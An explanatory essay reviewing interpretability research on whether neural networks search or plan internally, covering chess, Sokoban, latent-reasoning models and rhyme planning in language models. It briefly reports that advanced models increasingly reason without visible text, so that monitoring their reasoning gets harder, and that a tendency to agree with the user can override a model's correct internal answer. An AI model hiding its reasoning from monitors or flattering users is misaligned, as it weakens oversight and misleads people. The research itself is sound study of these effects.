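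*Beyond A∗* (Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) shows the move from imitation to something new more clearly. A∗ is a standard algorithm for finding shortest routes. For each position it has reached but not yet explored, it adds the distance travelled so far to an estimate of the distance remaining, then explores the position with the lowest total. Lehnert and colleagues recorded every step of A∗ on mazes and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which a worker pushes boxes onto marked squares and one bad push can make a solution impossible. They then trained transformers to write out the whole record, followed by the best plan.

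In one version of the maze task, A∗ broke ties by a fixed rule, so the preceding text always determined the next token. The models executed this prescribed search procedure, reproducing its record without a wrong token for more than 90% of new mazes, often over thousands of tokens.

In another version, A∗ broke ties at random, so a model trained on its searches could write different searches for the same puzzle. The researchers kept the searches that found an optimal plan in fewer tokens than the original, trained the model on those, and repeated the process. The final model, Searchformer, found an optimal plan for 93.7% of new Sokoban puzzles and used up to 26.8% fewer search steps than the A∗ program it had learned from. Its choices no longer came from that program, but it may have learned which way to break ties, which would be a better heuristic within the same search rather than a new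 kind of search.

Each of these models learned one puzzle from text that a search program had written. *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) extended the Countdown work by training a model on its own failed searches followed by the steps of the best solution, so that it learned to recover from failed searches. Developers of general reasoning models have since relied more on rewarding correct answers, and base models write some backtracking before that training begins.

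### Searching without words

A model may also search without writing anything down. The UK AI Security Institute reported that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, December 2026). Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that the ability to do this closely tracks improvements in the first stage of training (*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, November 2026).

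Some experimental models are built for such latent reasoning. The best known is Coconut, described in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024). Coconut feeds its last hidden state back in as the next input, instead of picking a token after each pass. After a set number of these steps, it returns to ordinary text and answers.

Hao and colleagues argue that a model can follow several branches at once if it carries a hidden state from one step to the next instead of a written word. Suppose that every dax is both a wug and a zug, every wug is a blicket, and Rex is a dax. Is Rex a blicket or a gorple? A written chain of thought has to continue with either "wug", which leads to the answer, or "zug", which is a dead end. A hidden state is a list of hundreds of numbers, so it could give some weight to both. The next step could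 then extend both branches, as in a breadth-first search, which explores all the options at one distance before going further.

Two groups tested this in 2026 by removing the latent steps. In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) adapted four existing language models to the Coconut method and gave them puzzles like the one about Rex. Without the latent steps, accuracy fell by at most one percentage point. The final answer was already dominant at the first latent step, so the models had found a shortcut and were carrying the answer through the later steps.

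In small networks trained from scratch on the puzzles, by contrast, the hidden states gave the most weight to the correct next step but kept some on the alternatives. Without the latent steps, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 13.8% in one two-layer network, and from 96% to 31% on average in three further runs. One hidden state can therefore hold several branches, but the evidence comes from small networks trained only on these puzzles. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues suggest that ordinary language training discourages this, because predicting the next token rewards a network for settling on one token in its last layers.

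*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) reports a similar result for Coconut and a related design, CODI. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models rarely needed any of their latent steps. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also trained models that could answer either immediately or after latent reasoning, using the same data for both modes. On the logic puzzles, the two modes' scores were within 0.4 percentage points of each other. The advantage earlier work credited to parallel search probably came from the training.

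Arithmetic problems did require the latent steps, and those steps were easy to read. One problem asks how long someone spent on three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. A Coconut model's hidden states, translated into tokens, gave 30, then 40, then 70. Across the models, the researchers could recover a known correct solution in 65% to 93% of the problems answered correctly, compared with at most 8% for solutions taken from other problems. The steps look much more like a worked calculation with the words left out than a search through alternatives, though recovering these numbers doesn't prove that the models used them.

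A model can also learn to look ahead before it chooses a token. For example, if the first blank in a small sudoku could be 1 or 3, but a later blank in the same row can only be 3, then the first must be 1. In *Thinking into the Future*, Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) trained a model to run several latent steps before selected tokens, with each step predicting one token further ahead. The model could then use these predictions to revise its next token. Accuracy on full-sized sudokus rose from 12.5% to 35.5%. Adding the same number of meaningless filler tokens made no difference, so the extra computation helped only when training had taught the model to use it for looking ahead.

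*Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (Cui and Ye, 2026) makes the most direct claim that models backtrack without words. It studies Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion weights that, unlike Coconut, runs the same four layers repeatedly before producing a token. Because Huginn's training varied the number of repetitions, researchers can stop it after any of them and see the answer it would give. Cui and Ye did this for 30 repetitions on 260 multiple-choice questions.

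Huginn was asked what starfish are, given that they are not fish. It at first gave similar probabilities to all four options, then favoured "fish", and finally switched to "echinoderm". Cui and Ye counted a switch as backtracking if one answer led for at least three repetitions in a row, and a different answer later did the same and became the final answer. This happened in 32% of cases, and accuracy was 34% higher in those cases than in the rest. In 72% of the switches, the abandoned answer was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question.

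The model also spent less time exploring easy choices, where the wrong options were implausible. The paper's summary puts the reduction at 54%, but in its detailed results, exploration took 54% more steps when the wrong options were plausible, which would make the reduction about 35%. When none of the options was right, the model never settled on one.

These results show that Huginn's top-ranked answer can improve as it computes, though only 52% of the switches led to the right answer. They don't show that switching caused the higher accuracy, because the questions that produce a switch may differ from the others, and Cui and Ye did not test the effect of blocking the switches. A switch also need not be backtracking, in the sense of returning to an earlier choice. All four options were in the question throughout, and a quick association with "fish" could be outweighed by a fact that took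 more repetitions to recall. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also cite a 2025 analysis of the same model by Lu and colleagues, which found evidence against structured step-by-step reasoning in its hidden states.

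## Do game-playing networks search without being told to?

Huginn's switches between answers were hard to interpret, partly because nobody can say which alternatives a network should go through before it answers a question about starfish. Search is easier to test for in games. In a chess puzzle, the right move works only because of particular moves that follow it, so researchers know which future moves to look for inside the network.

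### Strong chess without a search program

A network could also play well using heuristics alone. For *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) had the chess program Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in 10 million human games from the website Lichess. They then trained a transformer with 270 million weights to predict these estimates, of which there were about 15 billion. To choose a move, a short program runs the network once for each legal move and plays the one with the highest prediction, without examining the opponent's possible replies.

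The network reached a Lichess rating of 2895 in fast games against humans, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. One possible reason is that its occasional tactical mistakes do more damage against programs. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, getting every move right, compared with 95.6% for AlphaZero using 400 simulations per move. Only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions were in the training data, so recalling those positions explains very little of this result.

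Heuristics might explain the rest. Stockfish did the searching when the training data was prepared, and the network may have learned to recognise what good moves look like. A knight fork, for example, attacks two pieces at once and is often a good move whatever happens next. Alternatively, the network may have learned to follow lines of play through its layers. If so, deeper networks should do better. Ruoss and colleagues tested this on smaller models that all had the same number of weights. Networks with 2, 4, 8 and 16 layers solved 54.7%, 40.5%, 79.5% and 81.3% of puzzles, and 32 layers brought no further gain. Depth mostly helped, but a deeper network can also compute more complicated heuristics, so telling the two explanations apart requires examining the network's internal computations.

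### Looking for the third move

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela Chess Zero, the strongest neural chess engine, which works and learns much like AlphaZero. They switched off its tree search and examined only the policy network, a 15-layer transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token. Information about a move therefore tends to be stored in the hidden states of the squares involved.

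The researchers needed positions where simple heuristics were likely to fail. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and removed those that a smaller, weaker Leela network could solve, then those that the full network could not solve. About 22,500 remained. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The knight move loses a piece unless the rook move follows. The rook move is the third move, counting those of both players.

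If the network looks ahead, its hidden state for h4 should affect the probability of the knight move, although neither the knight nor the pawn goes to that square. Jenner and colleagues tested this with a causal intervention called activation patching. For each puzzle, they altered the position, for example by adding or removing one piece. They chose alterations that strongly affected the full network's preferred move but had little effect on the weaker network. They then ran the full network on the original position, but replaced its hidden state for one square, at one layer, with the state from the altered position.

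They measured the effect in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct move. At layer 10, replacing the state of the square where the third move ends lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability from 50% to 13%. For comparison, they took the square with the largest effect in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the squares where the first and third moves end. Replacing the states of these comparison squares lowered the log odds by 0.55 on average, enough to take a probability from 50% to about 37%.

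One attention head in layer 12 often carries this information from the third move's square to the first move's square. The head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 links between squares. Setting only the link between those two squares to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, while cutting the other 4,095 links together had far less effect.

Other heads link squares that a particular type of piece could move between. Jenner and colleagues found 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the third move is a rook move, the rook heads could help the network work out what the rook would do from its new square. In puzzles that continue beyond the third move, the researchers blocked these heads from carrying information out of that square. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

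Finally, they trained a probe to read the third move from the hidden states. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on a copy of the network with random weights. The probe alone would not prove that the network uses this information, but together with the interventions it is strong evidence that Leela's network looks ahead in difficult tactical positions.

In 83% of the selected puzzles, the first two moves end on the same square, usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles. Jenner and colleagues also followed only one line of play per puzzle, so they did not test whether the network compares several lines, as search requires.

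### Several moves and several lines

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's own third and fourth. Probes detected the seventh move's square with low accuracy, though still better than in a random network. The head in layer 12 also carried information back from later moves when the captures followed the same pattern. This suggests that the network learned one mechanism it can apply at several look-ahead distances.

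Cruz then looked at 609 puzzles in which the network gave each of two good first moves a probability of about one half. Disrupting the hidden state for the third move of one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other line, as one would expect if the probability of each first move depended on where it led. This is the best evidence that the network compares alternatives, though Cruz could not rule out sophisticated pattern matching.

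A study of a newer Leela network supports the idea of parallel lines of play. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke the network's computation into simpler units and traced which ones affected each candidate move. The pathways for different moves were largely separate and ran in parallel. This may come partly from the network's design, which scores each move from the hidden states of its starting and ending squares. If this is search, it resembles checking several options at once more than trying one and backing up.

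### Correct solutions that the network overrides

A network can find the right move by looking ahead and still not play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela's network would choose after each layer. Their method, an extension of the logit lens, switches off the contributions of all later layers and uses the network's output stage to convert the intermediate hidden states into move probabilities. The resulting moves make sense, and playing strength rises from a rating of 609 after the first layer to 1,670 after the second-last and 2,268 at the end. In one puzzle, the network's preferred move changed from a queen move to a capture, a check, a quiet rook move and, only at the end, the winning knight sacrifice.

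In many other puzzles, the correct move leads in a middle layer and then loses its lead. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. Using Jenner and colleagues' selection criteria, they found 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 puzzles that the network solved. They also required the network to give more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves once the earlier correct moves were on the board, so the network could finish all of these combinations even though it did not play the first move.

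One might suspect luck, since reading a move after every layer gives the network many chances to hit on the right one. Two findings count against this. In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the correct move still led after the attention step of the last layer and lost its lead only in the final processing step. Sandmann and colleagues also repeated the three look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles, with these results:

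- Activation patching gave the same pattern as in solved puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects.
- Cutting the single link in layer 12 again lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles.
- A probe read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles.

So look-ahead was working normally, but something else outweighed it. In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution involves a sacrifice. Most of the correct first moves are checks or captures, but in 68.3% of cases the network plays a quiet move instead. Nearly half of the solutions end in checkmate.

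This pattern suggested a learned preference for safe play. Sandmann and colleagues measured it with the hand-written formulas that an old version of Stockfish used to score king safety and threats. The moves favoured by the early and middle layers did more to create threats and expose the opposing king. The late layers gave more weight to protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

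The researchers then steered the network against this preference by changing the hidden states at the second-to-last layer in a direction that puts less weight on reducing the opponent's threats. With this change, the network solved 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 that it had previously missed and failed 129 that it had previously solved, while random changes of similar size did much worse.

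The 71.7% should be interpreted with care because solutions to puzzles are often aggressive, so a push towards aggression could help even when there is no suppressed solution. With steering, the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the general set that it had not solved at any layer. The evidence for overriding is strongest where the steering and look-ahead tests agree. Lin and colleagues describe a similar case in the newer network, which gave a probability of 28.8% to a checkmate in one move and 35.8% to a pawn capture. They traced this to units that put too much weight on defence.

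Sandmann and colleagues also checked whether training had taught the network to avoid these solutions. They ran the search that generates Leela's training targets on the forgotten puzzles, and it gave an average of 93.1% of its visits to the correct move. If these positions had come up in training, the network would have learned to play the solution. Most likely, the network learned to favor safe moves because they are usually right in ordinary games, and it applies this preference even in rare positions where it is wrong. With search switched on, Leela recovers the correct move after enough simulations.

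Finding an algorithm inside a network doesn't show that the algorithm determines the output. Look-ahead is only one of many parts of the network that contribute to each move's probability. In one forgotten puzzle, cutting the look-ahead link reduced the correct move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. The link had a causal effect, but the network would have played another move either way. To predict the network's choice, a researcher would also have to know how strongly the rest of the network favours other moves.

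Overriding also makes wrong answers harder to interpret. On a forgotten puzzle, Leela's network plays a natural-looking move and misses a checkmate, as a system with only heuristics might. Such a failure is therefore weak evidence that a network cannot look ahead.

### How a Sokoban network builds a plan

The most detailed account of a learned search concerns DRC, a network that plays Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle that Lehnert and colleagues used for Searchformer. DRC learned by trial and error, without being given the rules or shown a search. It received 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it put on a target, and lost 1 for taking a box off a target and 0.1 for every step. It runs its three layers three times before each step and keeps its hidden state between steps, so it can continue working on a plan as it moves.

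In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) set three conditions for calling this planning. The network must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. The researchers trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction in which the next box would leave it. When they drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew from both ends at once. In some levels, the network first formed a short route that was blocked and then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the network wait five steps before moving, its plans became more accurate.

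To test whether the plans affected behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They changed the hidden states to mark the short route as "never" and the start of the long route as pointing along it. Making these changes in the last layer led the worker to walk the long way in 98.8% of attempts, compared with 27.8% for random changes, and to push a box the long way in 80.6%, compared with 4.1%.

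Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that a probe could predict more than 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. They also found that the worker sometimes walks in a circle before touching any box, although each step lowers the score. These circles evidently give the network more time to compute. Its plans improve faster during them than at other times, and making the network wait six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles.

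The 2024 study concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search, because the researchers could not find a value for each competing plan. A later study by several of the same researchers then worked out how the network chooses between routes. The hidden state contains 96 grids, called channels, each with one number per square of the board. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, identified 59 of them as path channels, which store future movements. In a channel for pushing boxes right, for example, a high number on a square means that a box there will go right. The network builds a plan roughly like this:

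1. It puts positive numbers in the path channels next to boxes and targets.
2. Small sets of weights, called kernels, extend the paths one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The kernels for going straight are stronger than those for turning.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. The kernels spread these back along a blocked path and erase its last few squares.
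4. If two directions compete on the same square, each reduces the other's number. The stronger one soon suppresses the weaker.
5. Further channels pick out the worker's next step from the plan.

The third step is a form of backtracking. In one level, a path growing backwards from the target reached a junction where it could go straight up or turn. It went up, because the kernel for going straight is stronger, then turned at one wall and ran into another. Negative numbers spread back from that second wall and weakened the upward path from the junction. The branch that turned at the junction then became the stronger one and joined the path coming from the box.

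The researchers confirmed the cause by making the negative numbers at the wall positive. The blocked path then stayed in place, and the resulting plan ran through the wall. In 512 other levels, the same change stopped the neighbouring part of the path from fading in 85.1% of cases for channels that store distant moves, and in 48.9% for channels that store moves in the next ten steps or so. The lower figure may be due to competition between directions, which also produces negative numbers in the short-term channels.

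Taufeeque and colleagues also measured how much the network depends on its path channels. At each step, they erased what some of the channels had stored and let the network recompute it from the current board, which removed the long-term plan but left short-term calculations intact. Erasing the 59 path channels reduced the number of levels solved by 57.6%. There are only 37 other channels, so they also compared equal numbers. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced the number of levels solved by 41.3%, while erasing the 37 others reduced it by 10.5%. So the path channels hold most of the plan, but the others also contribute.

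This meets the definition of search. The network had more than one way to continue at the junction, and it dropped the one that ran into a wall. But its test for choosing a path is crude, because it keeps whichever path connects first and never scores complete plans. This could be why the 2024 study found no value for each plan. In one experiment, researchers gave the network two unfinished paths, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer one. When the longer path had three squares to go and the shorter had two, it chose the shorter. The shorter path usually connects first in normal play, so the network seems to prefer short routes without comparing their lengths.

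The search also has a limited range. On a board of 40 × 40 squares, the numbers faded after 10 to 15 squares and the path stopped growing. Multiplying some of the weights by 1.2 let the network solve a version of the junction level at that size. Much of the network's behaviour remains unexplained, including what determines when it switches from one box to another. Still, four other networks, trained from different random starting weights, developed the same kinds of channels and kernels.

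### How far this applies to language models

A network trained only to give good outputs can develop a search of its own. Leela's network learned to look ahead, and the Sokoban network learned to backtrack, without anyone writing those steps. These examples refute the general argument that such training can't produce search in language models. They don't show that it does, and language models differ from both networks in important ways.

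Chess and Sokoban have a few fixed rules and a fully visible board, and players who don't look ahead do badly. Each network stores information square by square, so its hidden state can represent a future move at the squares involved, but text has no such board. Leela's network learned from moves that a search had selected, while base models learn mostly from finished writing that leaves out the failed attempts.

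The Sokoban network also reuses its layers and keeps improving a plan between steps, while a standard transformer runs each layer once per token. This difference may matter less than it seems, because Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a Sokoban network without such a loop, and Leela's network is a transformer. But Taufeeque and colleagues warn that other types of network may learn quite different algorithms.

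Overriding seems more likely to carry over to language models, since it only requires a general preference to outweigh a correct computation late in the network. Sandmann and colleagues cite two studies that found something similar in language models. In one, false examples in the prompt led a model to drop a correct answer that researchers could read in its middle layers. In the other, a tendency to agree with the user had a similar effect. A language model that answers immediately also lacks the search that can correct the network's mistake before Leela moves.

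The methods are harder to transfer to language models than the findings. Jenner and colleagues could test for look-ahead because each chess puzzle had one best line of play, and they knew which square its third move would reach. Most sentences can continue in many acceptable ways, so researchers have no single future word to look for. Rhyming verse is an exception, because the rhyme leaves only a few words that could end the line.

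## Do language models plan words they have not yet written?

When a model writes a rhyming couplet, researchers know roughly which future words to look for inside it, but finding one wouldn't prove that the model planned it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. After it prints 4, a probe could probably read from its hidden state that it will print 24 ten numbers later. Yet the model only has to add 2 each time and doesn't need to prepare for 24.

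Hanna and Ameisen therefore define latent planning by what an internal representation causes. A model plans a word or concept if it has a representation of it that meets two conditions:

1. Forward planning: the representation causes the model to write the word later on, and not just as the next token.
2. Backward planning: the representation also causes the model to write earlier words that make the planned word fit.

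A model completing "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin" might meet only the forward condition. It may represent Austin as soon as it reads "Texas", and erasing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But it would write "is" whatever the capital was called.

### A rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". According to Anthropic, the researchers had guessed that it wrote word by word without much forethought.

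Single units in a language model often respond to many unrelated things. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a second network to approximate Claude using units, called features, that mostly respond to one concept each. They traced which features activated which others to produce the word "rabbit". Because the second network is an approximation, they tested their conclusions by changing the activity of these features in Claude itself.

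The sound of "grab it" activated features for both "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features then promoted the word "like" through features for comparisons. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the words leading up to the rhyme changed too. When they suppressed both candidates and added "green", taken from another poem, "green" became a likely ending. This change had no effect at tokens other than the line break.

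In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with an added word, "rabbit" or "green", in 70% of cases. Some of these lines lead up to the word well, such as "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which follows a line about moonlight. Others barely do, such as a line about a bot "who tried to be helpful and green". The 70% counts only the final word, so it measures forward planning. The evidence for backward planning consists of individual examples. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, so either the model doesn't always plan or the method misses some plans.

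In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) repeated the rabbit experiment on the newer Claude Opus 4.6. They trained one copy of the model to describe a hidden state in words and another to turn the description back into a hidden state. The description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They edited it to mention a mouse, and changed the model's hidden state to match. This changed the rhyme as intended only about half the time, and sometimes produced odd lines such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

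*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), another Anthropic study, contains a neater example of backward planning. According to Anthropic, the study's method identifies an internal pattern for each word that makes Claude more likely to use that word later. After "The soldier marched into the night", Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the researchers replaced the pattern for "fight" with the one for "light", the model wrote "morning light" instead of "coming fight". The planned word had affected the choice of the word before it.

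### Reasoning in two steps

A model can also use a word internally without writing it. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". It could have memorised the connection between the two cities, or first worked out that Dallas is in Texas. The researchers found features for Texas on the path from "Dallas" to "Austin" and replaced them with features for California, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". It had therefore used Texas as an intermediate step, although a direct association between Dallas and Austin also contributed to its original answer.

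*Verbalizable Representations* tested this on 50 two-step facts. One fact was the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. Replacing the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed Sonnet 4.5's answer from 8 to 6. Such swaps produced the predicted answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The swap might change the answer directly if the pattern for "spider" already contains some of the pattern for "8". To check this, the researchers also swapped the answers themselves and compared the layers at which each swap worked. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swaps of the answer, by about 17% of the network's depth, which is consistent with the model identifying the animal before it works out the number of legs.

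These experiments show that a model can carry out dependent steps within a single forward pass. They don't show search, because each step had only one possible answer (Dallas is in one state, and that state has one capital). A fixed procedure that looks up one fact and uses it to look up another would explain the result. This isn't latent planning either, since the answer is the next word. Not all internal calculations form such a chain. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers by combining a rough estimate with an exact last digit.

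### Planning one word ahead

Hanna and Ameisen studied the Qwen-3 family of open models, in five sizes from 0.6 to 14 billion weights. One task was to continue sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The best continuation is "an accountant", and the model has to anticipate the noun to choose "an" over "a".

When "a" was correct, every model chose it more than 80% of the time, but this is a weak test because "a" is much more common in English than "an". When "an" was correct, only the largest model chose it more than 80% of the time, and the two smallest always chose "a". Failure to find the answer does not fully explain the smaller models' errors. In a similar task, where four of five dogs leave, they could work out that one was left but still wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog".

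For each sentence, the researchers built a feature circuit, a map of the features that contributed to the output and their effects on one another. In the largest model, features for "accountant" were active before it wrote "a" or "an". They activated features that promote these articles, which made "an" more likely.

Hanna and Ameisen then took examples the models had got right and set the features for the planned noun to zero, which made "an" less likely. In examples the models had got wrong, they multiplied the same features by five, and "an" became much more likely. Neither change had much effect when the correct article was "a", presumably because a model can choose the common article without looking ahead. Boosting random features did not help.

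The researchers tested whether the features for "accountant" promote "an" directly, because the two words often appear together. They changed the planning features but froze all the others, so that only direct effects remained. The effects were much weaker, so the features in between also contribute. The model might also treat "an accountant" as one long word. Hanna and Ameisen reply that the models also planned in sentences like "there is 1 dog left", where this is less plausible.

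The 4- and 8-billion-weight models had similar mechanisms. When they failed to write "an", far fewer of their planning features were active than when they succeeded. The ability to plan one word ahead therefore seems to develop gradually with size in this family.

### Longer plans are rarer

Couplets require planning further ahead. Hanna and Ameisen gave the models 985 first lines and had them write the second, and the largest model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time. Its circuits suggest that it mostly began the second line without planning how it would end. Near the end of that line, features that detect line endings in verse became active, and attention heads retrieved the rhyme sound from the end of the first line.

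To test for forward planning, the researchers suppressed the features for the rhyme sound at the end of the first line and boosted those from another couplet. The largest model then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, so these features influenced the rhyme.

To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from both the original line and the line the model wrote when steered towards a new rhyme. They then had the model complete each line while still steering it towards the new rhyme. If the model had written the new line to lead up to that rhyme, it should have produced the rhyme more often when completing that line. It was about equally successful with both lines, so the earlier words did little to prepare for the rhyme.

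There were exceptions, in which the models planned a few words ahead rather than a whole line. In a small minority of couplets, a feature for a specific word, such as "night", was active in the largest model shortly before it wrote "in the night". Adding features of this type to unrelated stories led the larger models to write whole phrases, including "had a recurring dream".

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. In all 23, steering the model at the end of a question towards a different answer changed its choice between "a" and "an" to match. For couplets, they removed the last word of the second line a model had written and deleted the whole first line. The model then had to supply the missing word without seeing what it should rhyme with. Every model returned to the original rhyme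 sound more often than chance, so the rest of the line must have favoured it.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Maar and colleagues counted any tendency above chance as evidence of planning, but such a tendency could come from planning only a short final phrase, such as "in the night". A small shift in the use of "an" is also a weaker requirement than choosing it reliably. Hanna and Ameisen's test, however, may miss weak backward planning, because it keeps pushing the model towards the new rhyme whichever line the model is completing.

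### Where the rhyme is stored

A model may not need to store a plan, since it can look back at the first line when it writes the rhyme. This complicates experiments that change the hidden state at the end of the first line. If researchers make the state for "fright" resemble the state for "fear", the model may rhyme with "fear" only because it reads the altered state later. The line break is a better place to look for a plan, because it has no sound of its own to rhyme with.

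In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested models from the Qwen-3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. In the largest model of each family, a probe could predict the coming rhyme better from the line break than from the first word after it. But in ordinary prose, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guesses based on word frequency.

They then used activation patching, as Jenner and colleagues had on chess positions. They ran each model on pairs of first lines with different rhymes and copied hidden states from one run into the other. Copying the last word's state changed the rhyme in most models, but copying the line break's state clearly did so only in Gemma-3-27B. In that model, the last word's influence dropped sharply around layer 30 of 62, while the line break's influence rose. Copying the line break's state at layer 33 produced the other line's rhyme 63% of the time.

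In Qwen-3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the same change had almost no effect at any layer, although the probe could read the rhyme there. The problem in the 0, 2, 4, 6 example therefore also occurs in real models: a probe can find information about a future word that the model doesn't use.

Ma and Rui found that five attention heads in Gemma-3-27B copy the rhyme from a line's last word to the line break. Changing what these heads copied made the model produce the other rhyme 57% of the time, about 90% of the effect of replacing the whole hidden state. These patching tests used only five pairs of lines, so the percentages are rough, but a larger steering experiment gave the same pattern. Maar and colleagues also found strong effects at the line break only in Gemma-3-27B and the smaller Gemma-2-9B. Size alone can't explain this, since Llama-3.1-70B is much larger than either.

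### One target, several candidates or a comparison

A model can have a plan without having searched for it. It may hold one target word and write towards it, or hold several candidates until it settles on one. It would be searching only if it also worked out what would follow from each candidate and used this to choose between them.

The claim that language models can plan toward one particular word is well supported. Changing the planned word also changed the words before it in Claude 3.5 Haiku and Sonnet 4.5. The same happened in the largest Qwen-3 model that Hanna and Ameisen examined, where the effect covered one word. Maar and colleagues found weaker signs of such planning in many other open models.

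There is less evidence that models consider several candidates at once. The best case is Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had "rabbit" and "habit" active together and switched to one when researchers suppressed the other. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues looked for alternatives in small networks they had trained to find paths through graphs. Each graph had two correct paths and a decoy. Before a network wrote its answer, its hidden states shared more information with the correct path it did not choose than with the decoy. With ordinary next-token training, they shared 7.6 times as much on short paths and 1.45 times as much on longer ones. But the researchers did not change the hidden states, so the unused path may have had no influence on the choice.

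None of these studies shows a language model comparing candidates by their consequences. In the couplet, the model may have chosen "rabbit" simply because the first line mentions a carrot, which would be a heuristic. A better test would resemble Cruz's chess experiment, in which disrupting a later move in one line of play often made the network favour the other. For a couplet, researchers would disrupt the model's representation of the line that "rabbit" leads to and see whether the model then chose "habit".

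*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) tests models on a task that seems to require following consequences. Several paths of equal length start from one point, and the model has to name the first step on the path to a given endpoint without writing anything else. A small network trained from scratch managed paths of up to three steps. GPT-4o managed five after training on the task, and GPT-5.4 managed seven with a few examples and its written reasoning switched off. Models trained on five-step paths could sometimes handle eight, even though training on paths longer than five steps failed.

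However, the task can be solved without comparing any paths. Each point has only one way back toward the start, so a fixed procedure can trace the route from the goal. The small network's attention suggested that it did this. Xu and colleagues call the strategy backtracking, but it involves no failed attempts or returns to earlier choices. When they trained models to write the route out, the models learned to solve twenty-step paths in 20 training updates.

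## Do a model's answers look like the product of a search?

The experiments on rhymes and articles looked for plans inside the network. A reasoning model writes thousands of tokens before it answers, and if it searches as it writes, the text should show signs of that search. When a problem has several valid answers, the model should tend to give the one its search reaches first. Its written reasoning should also show some order in what it tries and drops.

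### Which valid answer a model gives

Each of the four valid arrangements in the seating puzzle is the first one that some depth-first search would reach:

| | Seats in the order 1, 2, 3 | Seats in the order 3, 2, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| People in name order | A1 B3 C2 | A3 B2 C1 |
| Person with the fewest options first | A2 B3 C1 | A3 B1 C2 |

A system that chose at random would give each arrangement about a quarter of the time. A system that always searched in one of these ways would keep giving the same arrangement, but would switch to another if the seats were listed in reverse.

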